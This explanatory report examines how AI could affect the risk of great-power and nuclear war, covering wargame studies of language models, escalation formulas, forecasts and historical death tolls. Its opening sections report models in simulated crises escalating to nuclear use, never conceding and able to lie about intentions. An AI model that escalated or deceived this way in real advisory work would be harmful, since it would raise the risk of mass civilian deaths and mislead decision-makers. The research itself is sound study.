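Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both leaders chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie.

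At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which is aimed at the enemy's homeland, in 76% of them. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one.

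Payne also reports unintended escalation in 86% of games, but this figure mostly reflects the rules. To imitate accidents, his program replaced between 5% and 15% of nuclear-level moves with something more aggressive. An average game had about 13 such moves, and 13 moves with a 15% risk each would produce at least one accident in 88% of games. Three moves reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one of them deliberately, and accidents caused the other two. In both of those cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a drastic but lesser step that was close enough to all-out war for an accident to take it the rest of the way.

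The rules also rewarded escalation, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. The side that made the more aggressive move generally gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive its move was, and a large enough lead won the game.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different design in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, including 76 crisis scenarios in which a model advised a real nuclear-armed state. The model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

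| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Setting | Eight invented nations | Two invented nuclear powers | Real nuclear-armed states |
| Format | 14-turn games | Games of up to 40 turns | Single questions, each asked five times |
| Nuclear use | Rare | 95% of games | Under 2% of answers |

The last two results are more similar than they look, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and the deadlines. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't fully explain it.

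The answers in the benchmark were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could therefore be advised to threaten a nuclear attack when asking again would have produced a non-nuclear recommendation.

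Models also recommended a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). This difference need not be a bias, since some states plan to threaten nuclear use early. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake, and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no clear difference for the other five models.

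### What a simulated game can show about real governments

No government is known to be planning to let a language model act as president. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting these models make nuclear decisions. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of models in bargaining and conflict games, also disclaims the idea that they simply mirror human leaders or states. Governments are more likely to use models as advisers, whose advice people can reject. But Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to depend on that advice and follow it with little thought, in which case the model would in effect make the decision.

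Whether an AI adviser makes war more likely depends on what a human adviser would have said. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the two by giving models and national-security experts the same wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say only that the models' responses can be more aggressive, and note that the game had no nuclear options. Their own benchmark has no human answers for comparison. So there is some evidence that models favor escalation more than experts do, but it doesn't cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, which matters most to the death toll.

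Human players are also an imperfect standard for judging models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with university students who played the same four simulations. Students and experts in a simulation know that nobody will die if they choose badly. Real leaders may be more careful, or fear and exhaustion may make their decisions worse.

Even before language models, wargames that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use, according to 2021 research by John Emery that Rivera and colleagues cite. Emery suggested that the computer models left out harms that are not material, and that players judge more carefully when they feel how serious a decision is. If he is right, an AI adviser could do harm even with sensible advice, by making a nuclear attack feel like a less serious decision.

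The wording of a test can determine its result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a scenario in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them always won. Several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same choice appeared as a move in a board game. A high rate of nuclear strikes in a game is therefore weak evidence of how a model would answer an officer who asked plainly. However, military planning software might well present the decision as a list of moves, much as the game did.

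No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the rates in Payne's games look far too high. He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962, or that eighty years may be too short a record to judge by and human restraint may be weaker than it appears. The second explanation is hard to rule out, but even if it is right, the 95% figure is not a sound forecast, because the rules of the games strongly favored escalation.

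These experiments give some evidence of whether a model is fit to advise in a crisis, but they don't show how much AI raises the chance of war. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and would have been badly surprised by its advice in a crisis with an ultimatum. Laboratories have since replaced all the models in these studies, and the newer ones could be better or worse.

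### How a smaller war could draw in the great powers

The Chinese ship incident happened during a war between the United States and Iran, which is not a great power. Kempkey and colleagues examine how such wars could grow into great-power wars, and break the risk into four factors:

great-power wars = rate of smaller wars × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

Involvement is the share of smaller wars in which great powers back opposing sides. Escalation is the share of those wars that put the great powers under pressure to fight each other, and de-escalation is the share of these cases that the powers manage to calm. Kempkey and colleagues write the result as a probability. If the first factor is the number of wars per year, the product is strictly an expected number of great-power wars per year, but the two values are almost equal when the risk is small.

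As an invented example of the formula, suppose that five smaller wars start each year, great powers take opposing sides in 20% of them, 25% of those become dangerous, and leaders calm 99% of the dangerous ones. The risk of a great-power war is then 0.25% a year. If great powers take opposing sides in 22% of the smaller wars, the risk rises to 0.275%. If that share stays at 20% but leaders calm only 98% of the dangerous wars, the risk doubles to 0.5%. A small drop in leaders' success at calming dangerous wars can therefore raise the risk more than a larger increase in great-power involvement.

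During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of wars, none of which led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this seemingly reassuring record to successful, and sometimes barely successful, management of a risk that stayed high throughout. The record is consistent with that explanation. If there had been 50 such wars, each with a 2% chance of escalating, there would still have been a 36% chance that none escalated.

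The count of zero also depends on which countries qualify as great powers. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so the Korean War was a great-power war if China already counted as a great power. Kempkey and colleagues treat it as a close call.

According to one account, de-escalation worked during the Cold War because the superpowers had built channels of communication and usually had hours to decide. They also recognized each other's nuclear red lines and could keep some distance from the forces they supported. AI could weaken several of these protections. A local ally's autonomous weapon might misidentify its target and hit a great power's ship. Sharing AI surveillance could tie a great power more closely to its ally's operations, and disinformation could make messages between rivals harder to trust.

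AI could also help great powers avoid fighting each other. Cheap autonomous weapons make it easier to support one side of a war secretly, and a government that can deny its involvement has less need to escalate to protect its reputation. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous when it invaded openly. The factors in the formula are therefore not independent, because a great power that gets more deeply involved in a war may also try harder to keep it from escalating.

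Many conflicts could escalate. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They consider the South China Sea especially dangerous because an attack on a Philippine ship could trigger the country's mutual defense treaty with the United States. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power backers, and at least six outside states have supported sides in Sudan's civil war.

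Smaller wars can also raise the risk even if they do not spread. They let armed forces test AI weapons, which can speed up an arms race, and they add to distrust between the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues represent this effect as a multiplier on the existing rate of great-power crises, where 1 means no effect, but do not estimate its value.

Kempkey and colleagues consider it somewhat likely that, as AI advances, direct escalation, in which a smaller war draws in the great powers, will raise the risk of great-power war, though the increase may be small. Taking direct escalation, growing distrust and the arms race together, they judge that an increase in smaller wars would probably make a great-power war more likely. These judgments cover only the direction of the effect. The formula is useful for seeing which changes would matter, but nobody has good numbers to put into it, so forecasts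 of great-power war have to be based on something else.

### Human control and better warning

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some kind of commitment to keep decisions about nuclear use in human hands, according to Jensen and colleagues. The Arms Control Association calls this consensus encouraging but points out that it is not binding.

If governments keep the promise, the popular fear of a computer launching missiles by itself is misplaced. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, argues that the danger comes from people. Slovic and Lin would agree that a person is likely to give the order, but they find this less reassuring because AI can mislead that person. The Chinese ship incident supports them. People were in control throughout, yet they prepared to board a ship because of a chatbot's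 mistake. But a person also stopped the operation, which an automatic system might not have done.

A government might also break the promise on purpose. If a rival doubts that a president would order a nuclear attack, an automatic system could make the threat more believable. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control. A more believable threat could prevent a war by deterring the rival from testing it. But automation would also remove the last person who could recognize a false alarm, so it might make war less likely in most crises and far more deadly if deterrence failed.

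AI could make unplanned wars less likely by improving warning and analysis. Software can compare radar, satellite and other data much faster than people can, and may detect when one sensor's readings conflict with the rest. Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to decide. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, cutting the time needed to confirm the warning from 10 minutes to two increases the most time a president could have from 20 minutes to 28. The benefit disappears if the software is unreliable, or if the armed forces use the time saved to strike sooner.

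Agreements between the United States and China might also help. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent reported an understanding on human involvement in military operations, but it would not have prevented the ship incident, because humans were involved from the beginning.

The AI safety channel that the two governments agreed on in September could be more useful, especially after a mistake. If American troops had boarded the ship, Washington could have used the channel to explain the error before China responded, but Beijing would still have had to believe the explanation. In Payne's games, a player knew when its own move was an accident, but its opponent saw only the attack. Real governments have the same problem, and it is worse because a state that attacked deliberately would also have reason to call the attack an accident. Washington could have made its explanation more convincing by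 withdrawing its troops at once, paying compensation and showing China the faulty report.

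## How likely a great-power war is, with and without advanced AI

Estimates of the chance of a great-power war rest either on how often such wars have happened or on the judgment of people who study them. The historical record since 1945 is thin, with no direct war between great powers unless the Korean War counts. Counting it gives one war in 81 years, or about 1.2% a year. Excluding it gives a count of zero, but the annual rate could still be above zero. For such cases, statisticians often use the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of years without a war to get the highest annual rate that still fits the record reasonably well. Here that is 3.7%. At that rate, 81 years of peace between great powers would have had about a 5% chance, compared with 44% at a rate of 1% a year.

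Going further back doesn't settle whether the risk of great-power war has fallen. Two world wars in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945 is a rate of about 1.5% a year, and at that rate there was a 29% chance of getting from 1945 to today without a third. The long peace could therefore be luck. Smaller great-power wars, such as the one between France and Prussia in 1870, used to be more common, so their absence since 1945 is better evidence of a real change. In 2022, Stephen Clare, who studied great-power conflict at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, leaned toward the view that the risk is constant and large wars are simply rare, but gave at least a 30% chance to the view that the risk fell after World War II. Clare's best guess was a 35% chance of a serious war between great powers by 2100.

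### Annual and cumulative risk

Forecasts cover different periods, so comparing them means converting them to annual rates. If the chance of war is p in every year, the chance of n years without war is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one war is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The formula p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) converts a total risk P over n years back into an annual risk p. A 5% chance over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045 is 1 − 0.95^(1/21), or about 0.24% a year. Clare's 35% by 2100 is about 0.55% a year. Dividing the total risk by the number of years gives almost the same answer when the risk is small, but not when it is large. For example, a risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, not 100%.

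The formula assumes the same risk every year. A 2% risk in each of two tense years and 0.05% in each of the other 19 also gives a total near 5%. If the danger peaks when one country is about to build AGI, the average rate understates the risk in those years.

### Forecasts of direct fighting

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts, carried out that year for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. The survey included 110 experts, most of whom had worked on nuclear policy for at least five years, and 41 superforecasters, people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires.

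Participants estimated the chance of several conflicts before 2030 and said how their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would change if each one happened. A nuclear catastrophe here means that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. "Fighting" in the table means more than 500 deaths in a calendar year, half the usual threshold for a war.

| Event before 2030 | Chance, experts | Effect on nuclear forecast | Chance, superforecasters | Effect on nuclear forecast |
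|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |
| US–China fighting | 10% | × 1.8 | 6% | × 2 |
| US–Russia fighting | 5% | × 3.1 | 1.8% | × 2.8 |
| Russia fights another NATO member | 10% | × 3 | 5.5% | × 1.9 |

If US–China and US–Russia fighting were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 14% chance of at least one before 2030, and the superforecasters' about 8%. Spread over the roughly five and a half years that remained, those chances are about 2.7% and 1.4% a year, well above Clare's rate. The gap is partly due to the forecasts' lower death threshold.

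Later forecasts of a Chinese attack on Taiwan are lower. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) reported a crowd consensus of a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island within six months. That is about 2% a year, compared with 4.9% a year from the 2024 experts, who were asked only about an invasion. However, preparations for an invasion would probably be visible months ahead, so the six months after the forecast may be safer than an average half-year.

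Metaculus users have answered broader questions. On *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021), 406 forecasters put the chance at 10% in October 2025. On *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, which requires at least 10 million deaths, about 3,300 forecasters put it at 22% in September 2026, or 1.1% a year.

Some widely quoted figures are the share of people who expect a war, not the probability of one. Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?* quotes a 2025 survey by the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, in which 40% of respondents expected a world war within a decade. Such a share would rise from 0% to 100% if every respondent's estimate of the chance of war went from 45% to 55%.

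### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

The median expert in the 2024 survey gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, or about 0.05% a year. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave 10%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%.

This spread affects the expected death toll, which depends on the mean probability rather than the median. A quarter of the experts answered 18.5% or more, the next quarter at least 5%, and the next at least 1%. Even if the remaining quarter answered zero, the mean must have been above 6%, and it was probably much higher.

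Participants with high forecasts pointed to current conflicts, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts cited deterrence and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. Some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities, which they thought unlikely.

Great-power war accounts for only part of the 5%. Williams and colleagues asked participants which of five pairs of adversaries would be the main cause if a catastrophe happened: Russia and NATO, the United States and China, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, or Israel and Iran. Participants spread the risk fairly evenly, with Russia and NATO first. The median expert put 20% to 25% on Russia and NATO and 10% to 15% on the United States and China. The higher figure in each range came from experts who had chosen that pair as their specialty. Together,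 the two pairs account for 30% to 40% of the risk, or a chance of roughly 1.5% to 2% by 2045. A war in Korea could add to that by drawing in the United States and China.

An invasion of Taiwan would multiply the median expert's forecast by 2.3, from 5% to about 11.5%. If the chance of an invasion is 25%, the risk without one must be about 2.8% to keep the overall forecast at 5%. The risk with an invasion is therefore about four times the risk without one. But participants were saying what they would infer from news of an invasion, so the difference could reflect a general worsening of relations as well as the effect of the invasion itself.

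The multipliers also show how rough these numbers are. The experts' forecast rises more after an invasion of Taiwan than after fighting between American and Chinese forces, even though the fighting is closer to a nuclear war. Only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers on the effects of these two events.

By the experts' numbers, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would be about 9% after US–China fighting and 15% after US–Russia fighting. For superforecasters, the figures are 2% and 3%. Both groups evidently expect most great-power clashes to end without a nuclear catastrophe.

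The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about a much larger disaster in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated in teams before settling on their forecasts. The question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within a five-year period. The 13 nuclear experts gave medians of 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. The 88 superforecasters gave 0.5%, 1.8% and 4% for the same years.

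These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey. A disaster that kills 800 million people must be less likely than one that kills 10 million, yet superforecasters in 2022 gave the larger disaster a slightly higher annual probability than superforecasters in 2024 gave the smaller one. The 2022 tournament began a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, which may have raised its forecasts. Superforecasters may also be unable to distinguish reliably between annual risks of 0.05% and 0.06%, or even 0.2%.

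In 2019, Luisa Rodriguez combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts, and estimated the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. That comes to 7.7% over 21 years, which is higher than the median expert estimate from 2024 for all pairs of adversaries combined. However, Rodriguez's estimate includes exchanges that kill fewer than 10 million people.

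| Forecast | Event | Published figure | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, 2022 | Serious great-power war | 35% by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Stevens, 2025 value | US–Russia war | 10% before 2050 | 0.4% |
| Metaculus, 2026 value | World war, at least 10 million deaths | 22% before 2050 | 1.1% |
| Clare, 2022 | War deadlier than World War II | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
| Rodriguez, 2019 | US–Russia nuclear exchange | 0.38% a year | 0.38% |
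| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 3.4% by 2050 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 1.8% by 2050 | 0.06% |

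Metaculus users put the chance of a world war at 1.1% a year, or 20% between 2024 and 2045. Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing 10 million people in that time at only 1%. Both can be right only if large conventional wars are surprisingly likely, with at least 19 of every 20 such world wars reaching 10 million deaths mainly by non-nuclear means. World War II shows that this is possible, but it is more likely that the two groups disagree about the risk of war.

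### From the first shots to nuclear use

The death toll also depends on how often a conventional war turns nuclear. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton examined this in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. In three workshops, 36 forecasters and specialists considered hypothetical crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would pass through five further stages: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

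Their answers differed enormously. In one of the China scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of an attack on an American state were twenty orders of magnitude apart. Part of the gap arises because multiplying the probabilities of several steps compounds moderate disagreements about each one. If one person gives each of five steps a 10% chance and another gives each step 1%, their final estimates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion.

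Participants agreed more about what would follow the first nuclear use. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach an American state. The definition of nuclear use included a test or demonstration outside the adversary's own territory, so a war could turn nuclear without a nuclear weapon killing anyone. Most participants thought a war was most likely to turn nuclear in this way.

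Kwong and colleagues hoped to find out whether a crisis with China was more dangerous than one with Russia or North Korea, but the answers varied too much to tell. Anyone calculating expected deaths therefore can't take the chance of nuclear escalation from this study and has to try several values.

### Forecasts that take AI into account

No large survey has estimated the probability of a great-power war both with and without advanced AI. Ordinary forecasts can't be used as estimates for a world without it, because the forecasters knew that AI was advancing. Metaculus lists the approach of AGI among the main reasons to expect a world war before 2050, so its 22% forecast already includes some risk from AI.

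The 2024 survey touched on AI in two places. One was the possibility that missile submarines would become easier to detect, which many analysts fear AI will cause. This possibility did not change the median participant's nuclear forecast, though some participants raised theirs and others lowered theirs. The median view fits Fearon's argument that nuclear states could adapt.

The other was a proposed agreement among the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and suspend its most dangerous uses. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. This suggests the median expert attributed at least a fifth of the risk to AI in nuclear command, unless the experts also expected the agreement to help in other ways. The experts gave the agreement a 20% chance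 of adoption, and the superforecasters 9%. Both groups expected a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis to reduce the risk somewhat more, by 25% and 15% respectively.

For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked Metaculus's best forecasters whether neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, would become an essential part of nuclear command by 2028. The forecasters gave 20% for the United States and 15% for China. These numbers understate how likely they thought adoption was, because the question also required public evidence of it by 2038. One forecaster put the chance of Chinese adoption at 70% but the chance of its becoming public at only 15%, or about 10% for both.

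Metaculus has also asked about the world after AGI. Only 34 forecasters had answered *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) by October 2025, when they put the chance at 30%. Deterrence could fail in this sense without a war, for instance if one country could disarm another and the weaker one gave in. On a companion Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, 36 forecasters put the chance at 10% in November 2024, and 60 put it at 8% a year later.

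Whether 8% is high depends on the period it covers. In October 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, so five years after AGI would be late 2035. If the question counts any world war between late 2025 and late 2035, 8% is about 0.8% a year, slightly below the general Metaculus rate of 1.1%, which would suggest that AGI adds nothing to the risk. If it counts only the five years after AGI, 8% is about 1.7% a year, which would suggest that AGI raises the risk by about half. With so few forecasters, neither result is strong evidence.

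The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest comparison, based on a survey of AI experts conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity if AI progresses slowly, and 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. By the end of the century, the figures are 2% and 10%. This is roughly a comparison with and without advanced AI, but it covers every kind of AI-related catastrophe, including AI that escapes human control, and nobody knows how much of the difference comes from war.

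### Why the forecasters disagree

The experts' median in the 2024 survey was five times the superforecasters', but the two groups did not hold clearly different views about nuclear weapons. Participants chose the statement closest to their opinion on four disputed issues, including how fragile deterrence is and whether a nuclear strike would bring retaliation, and Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of them. Both groups also made similar adjustments for US–Russia fighting. They seem to differ in how they turn a general belief that nuclear war is unlikely into a starting number.

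Superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened, and a nuclear catastrophe never has. Experts know more ways one could happen, and people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become experts on it. The gap between the two groups was even larger for an accidental nuclear detonation before 2030, with a median estimate of 1% among experts and 0.05% among superforecasters. In the Carnegie workshops, by contrast, estimates did not visibly vary with expertise, though they were so spread out that a modest difference would not have shown.

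Superforecasters' good record comes mostly from questions that resolve within six months. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts* (Tetlock et al., 2023) checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Expertise can help over decades on some subjects, but there is no way yet to tell whether great-power war is one of them.

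Even if no nuclear catastrophe happens by 2045, that won't settle the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts either. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the experts 95%, so twenty-one years without a catastrophe would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.04.

Near misses offer more data, but judging how close each came to war is subjective. Suppose, for illustration, that the Cold War had ten serious close calls. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was about 10%. At 5% each, it was about 40%. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates tended to put more weight on such incidents, and some noted that governments may still be keeping others secret.

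### Whether older forecasts still hold

Most of these numbers predate the advances of 2026. The tournament's participants badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal performance that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Much else has changed since the 2024 survey, for the worse (the end of New START, the war with Iran, the Chinese ship incident) and for the better (the US–China channel on AI safety).

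Metaculus users' forecast of a world war before 2050 fell from 25% in June 2026 to 22% in September. But the forecast can lag behind events, because many people answer such questions once and never update their answers.

Faster AI progress could change a forecast of war even if the forecaster's view of how AI affects war stayed the same. Someone who expected AGI in 2050, and thought the danger would peak around its arrival, would have left most of that danger out of a forecast of war by 2045. If they now expected AGI in 2030, they would include all of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on the institute's AI panel still gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, expects it around 2050. Their definition is demanding, since the AI must outdo most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation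 at a limited cost. If Metaculus's earlier date is closer to the truth, forecasts to 2045 that assumed a late AGI are probably too low, but no survey has measured by how much.

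## Deaths in a war without nuclear weapons

The two world wars are the main examples of great powers fighting at full strength with conventional weapons. The atomic bombs that the United States used on Japan caused well under 1% of the deaths in World War II. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) collects historians' estimates for 565 conflicts since the year 1. For World War I, the estimates run from 14.7 to 18.4 million deaths, with a middle value of 15.4 million. For World War II, they run from 48 to 85 million, with a middle value of 73 million, and the gap between the lowest and highest is about twice the toll of World War I.

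World War I killed about 9 to 10 million soldiers. Among civilians, hunger and disease killed more people than violence did. By common estimates, World War II killed 21 to 25 million soldiers, including about 5 million who died as prisoners, and around 50 million civilians. Hunger and disease killed perhaps 19 to 28 million of those civilians, while bombing, massacres and genocide killed most of the others. Some victims of hunger lived far from the fighting, including the roughly two to three million people who died in the 1943 famine in Bengal, in British India.

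The full toll of World War II was three to five times its roughly 17 million battle deaths. In China's Taiping rebellion in the 19th century, total deaths were probably more than 100 times battle deaths. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, cites estimates of roughly 100,000 killed in action and tens of millions of total deaths. It also notes that disease killed more American military personnel than the enemy did in every US war before World War II. Medicine has since cut those losses in rich countries, but it does much less for civilians who have lost their food supply or their hospitals.

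### Why the average past war misleads

Most wars are far smaller than the world wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The median war had about 7,900 battle deaths. World War II alone adds 175,000 battle deaths to the average, or 22 times the median.

Clauset finds that the larger wars fit a power law, a curve on which very large events are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve. Above 7,061 battle deaths, the chance that a war reaches at least x deaths is roughly

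(7,061 / x)^0.53.

A war ten times as large is therefore about 30% as likely. Because likelihood falls more slowly than size grows, the rarest wars contribute the most to the average. With an exponent below 1, the curve has no finite average unless something limits the size of a war. The table applies several limits to Clauset's curve.

| Largest possible war, in battle deaths | Median war | Average war |
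|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 25,000 | 240,000 |
| 100 million | 26,000 | 710,000 |
| 1 billion | 26,000 | 2.1 million |
| 8.3 billion (everyone alive) | 26,000 | 5.7 million |

The limit hardly affects the median, but it changes the average by a factor of more than 20. No war has come near the higher limits, so the data can't show which limit is right.

Cirillo and Taleb limit the deaths in any one conflict to the world's population. They stretch the scale of deaths so that this limit moves to infinity, fit a curve to the largest conflicts, and then convert the result back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and their corrected average is 36.9 million. The recorded average is too low because the record is too short to include the worst wars that could happen.

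These two averages are high partly because Cirillo and Taleb scale each toll to the modern population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, which scales to about 390 million. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that the original figure could be ten times too high. Clauset objects to this scaling because there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population.

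The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) summarizes Bear Braumoeller's results from the same dataset Clauset used. A war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as World War I. If the world continues to have 50 wars a century, the chance of one with battle deaths above 1% of humanity, or at least 70 million, is about 13% per century. Clauset's curve gives about 18%. Both estimates assume that a war between nuclear powers can grow as earlier wars did.

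### Whether large wars have become rarer

Clauset counts 19 wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. When he simulated histories in which the risk never changed, most contained an equally quiet period. The recent pattern would have to last about another century to be statistically convincing evidence that the risk has fallen. Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from a longer record. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have been 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one are weak evidence of a decline.

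Spagat and his co-authors disagree, partly because the dataset that Clauset and Braumoeller used leaves out many wars before 1914. It counts only states that Britain or France recognized at the time, and it includes no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, which makes the 19th century look too peaceful. Using Project Mars, a newer dataset that lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, Spagat and his co-authors find that the rate of new wars, including relatively large ones, fell dramatically after 1950. They connect the change to the Korean War, from which both blocs learned that trying to overturn the status quo by force was very risky.

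Their data are better suited to the question, and a real decline seems more likely than not. But the decline is mainly in how often wars start, so it bears more on the probability of a great-power war than on its death toll. Both sides of the debate accept that war sizes have a long tail. A great-power war is also unlike the typical war in either dataset because the countries involved have much larger armed forces and economies.

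### War games over Taiwan

A more direct approach is to simulate a particular war. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. Most games covered about three weeks of fighting. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports that China usually failed to conquer the island, but that all sides suffered heavy losses.

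In the three games that used the most likely assumptions, the United States lost an average of 270 combat aircraft and 17 ships, including two aircraft carriers in every game. China lost 155 aircraft and 138 major ships. The designers estimated human losses from the equipment and units destroyed:

- About 3,200 Americans died, or roughly 140 a day. The United States lost about 30 a day at the height of the Vietnam War and 300 a day in World War II.
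- Taiwan's army had about 3,500 casualties (killed, wounded or missing), a third of them killed.
- China had about 7,000 casualties on land, a third of them killed, and lost another 15,000 soldiers at sea, half of them killed. More than 30,000 survivors on Taiwan would probably have become prisoners.

These figures total about 14,000 deaths, excluding Japanese forces, the crews of Taiwan's 26 sunken warships, and civilians. Less favorable assumptions produced higher losses. In two of the pessimistic games, the United States lost more than 740 aircraft.

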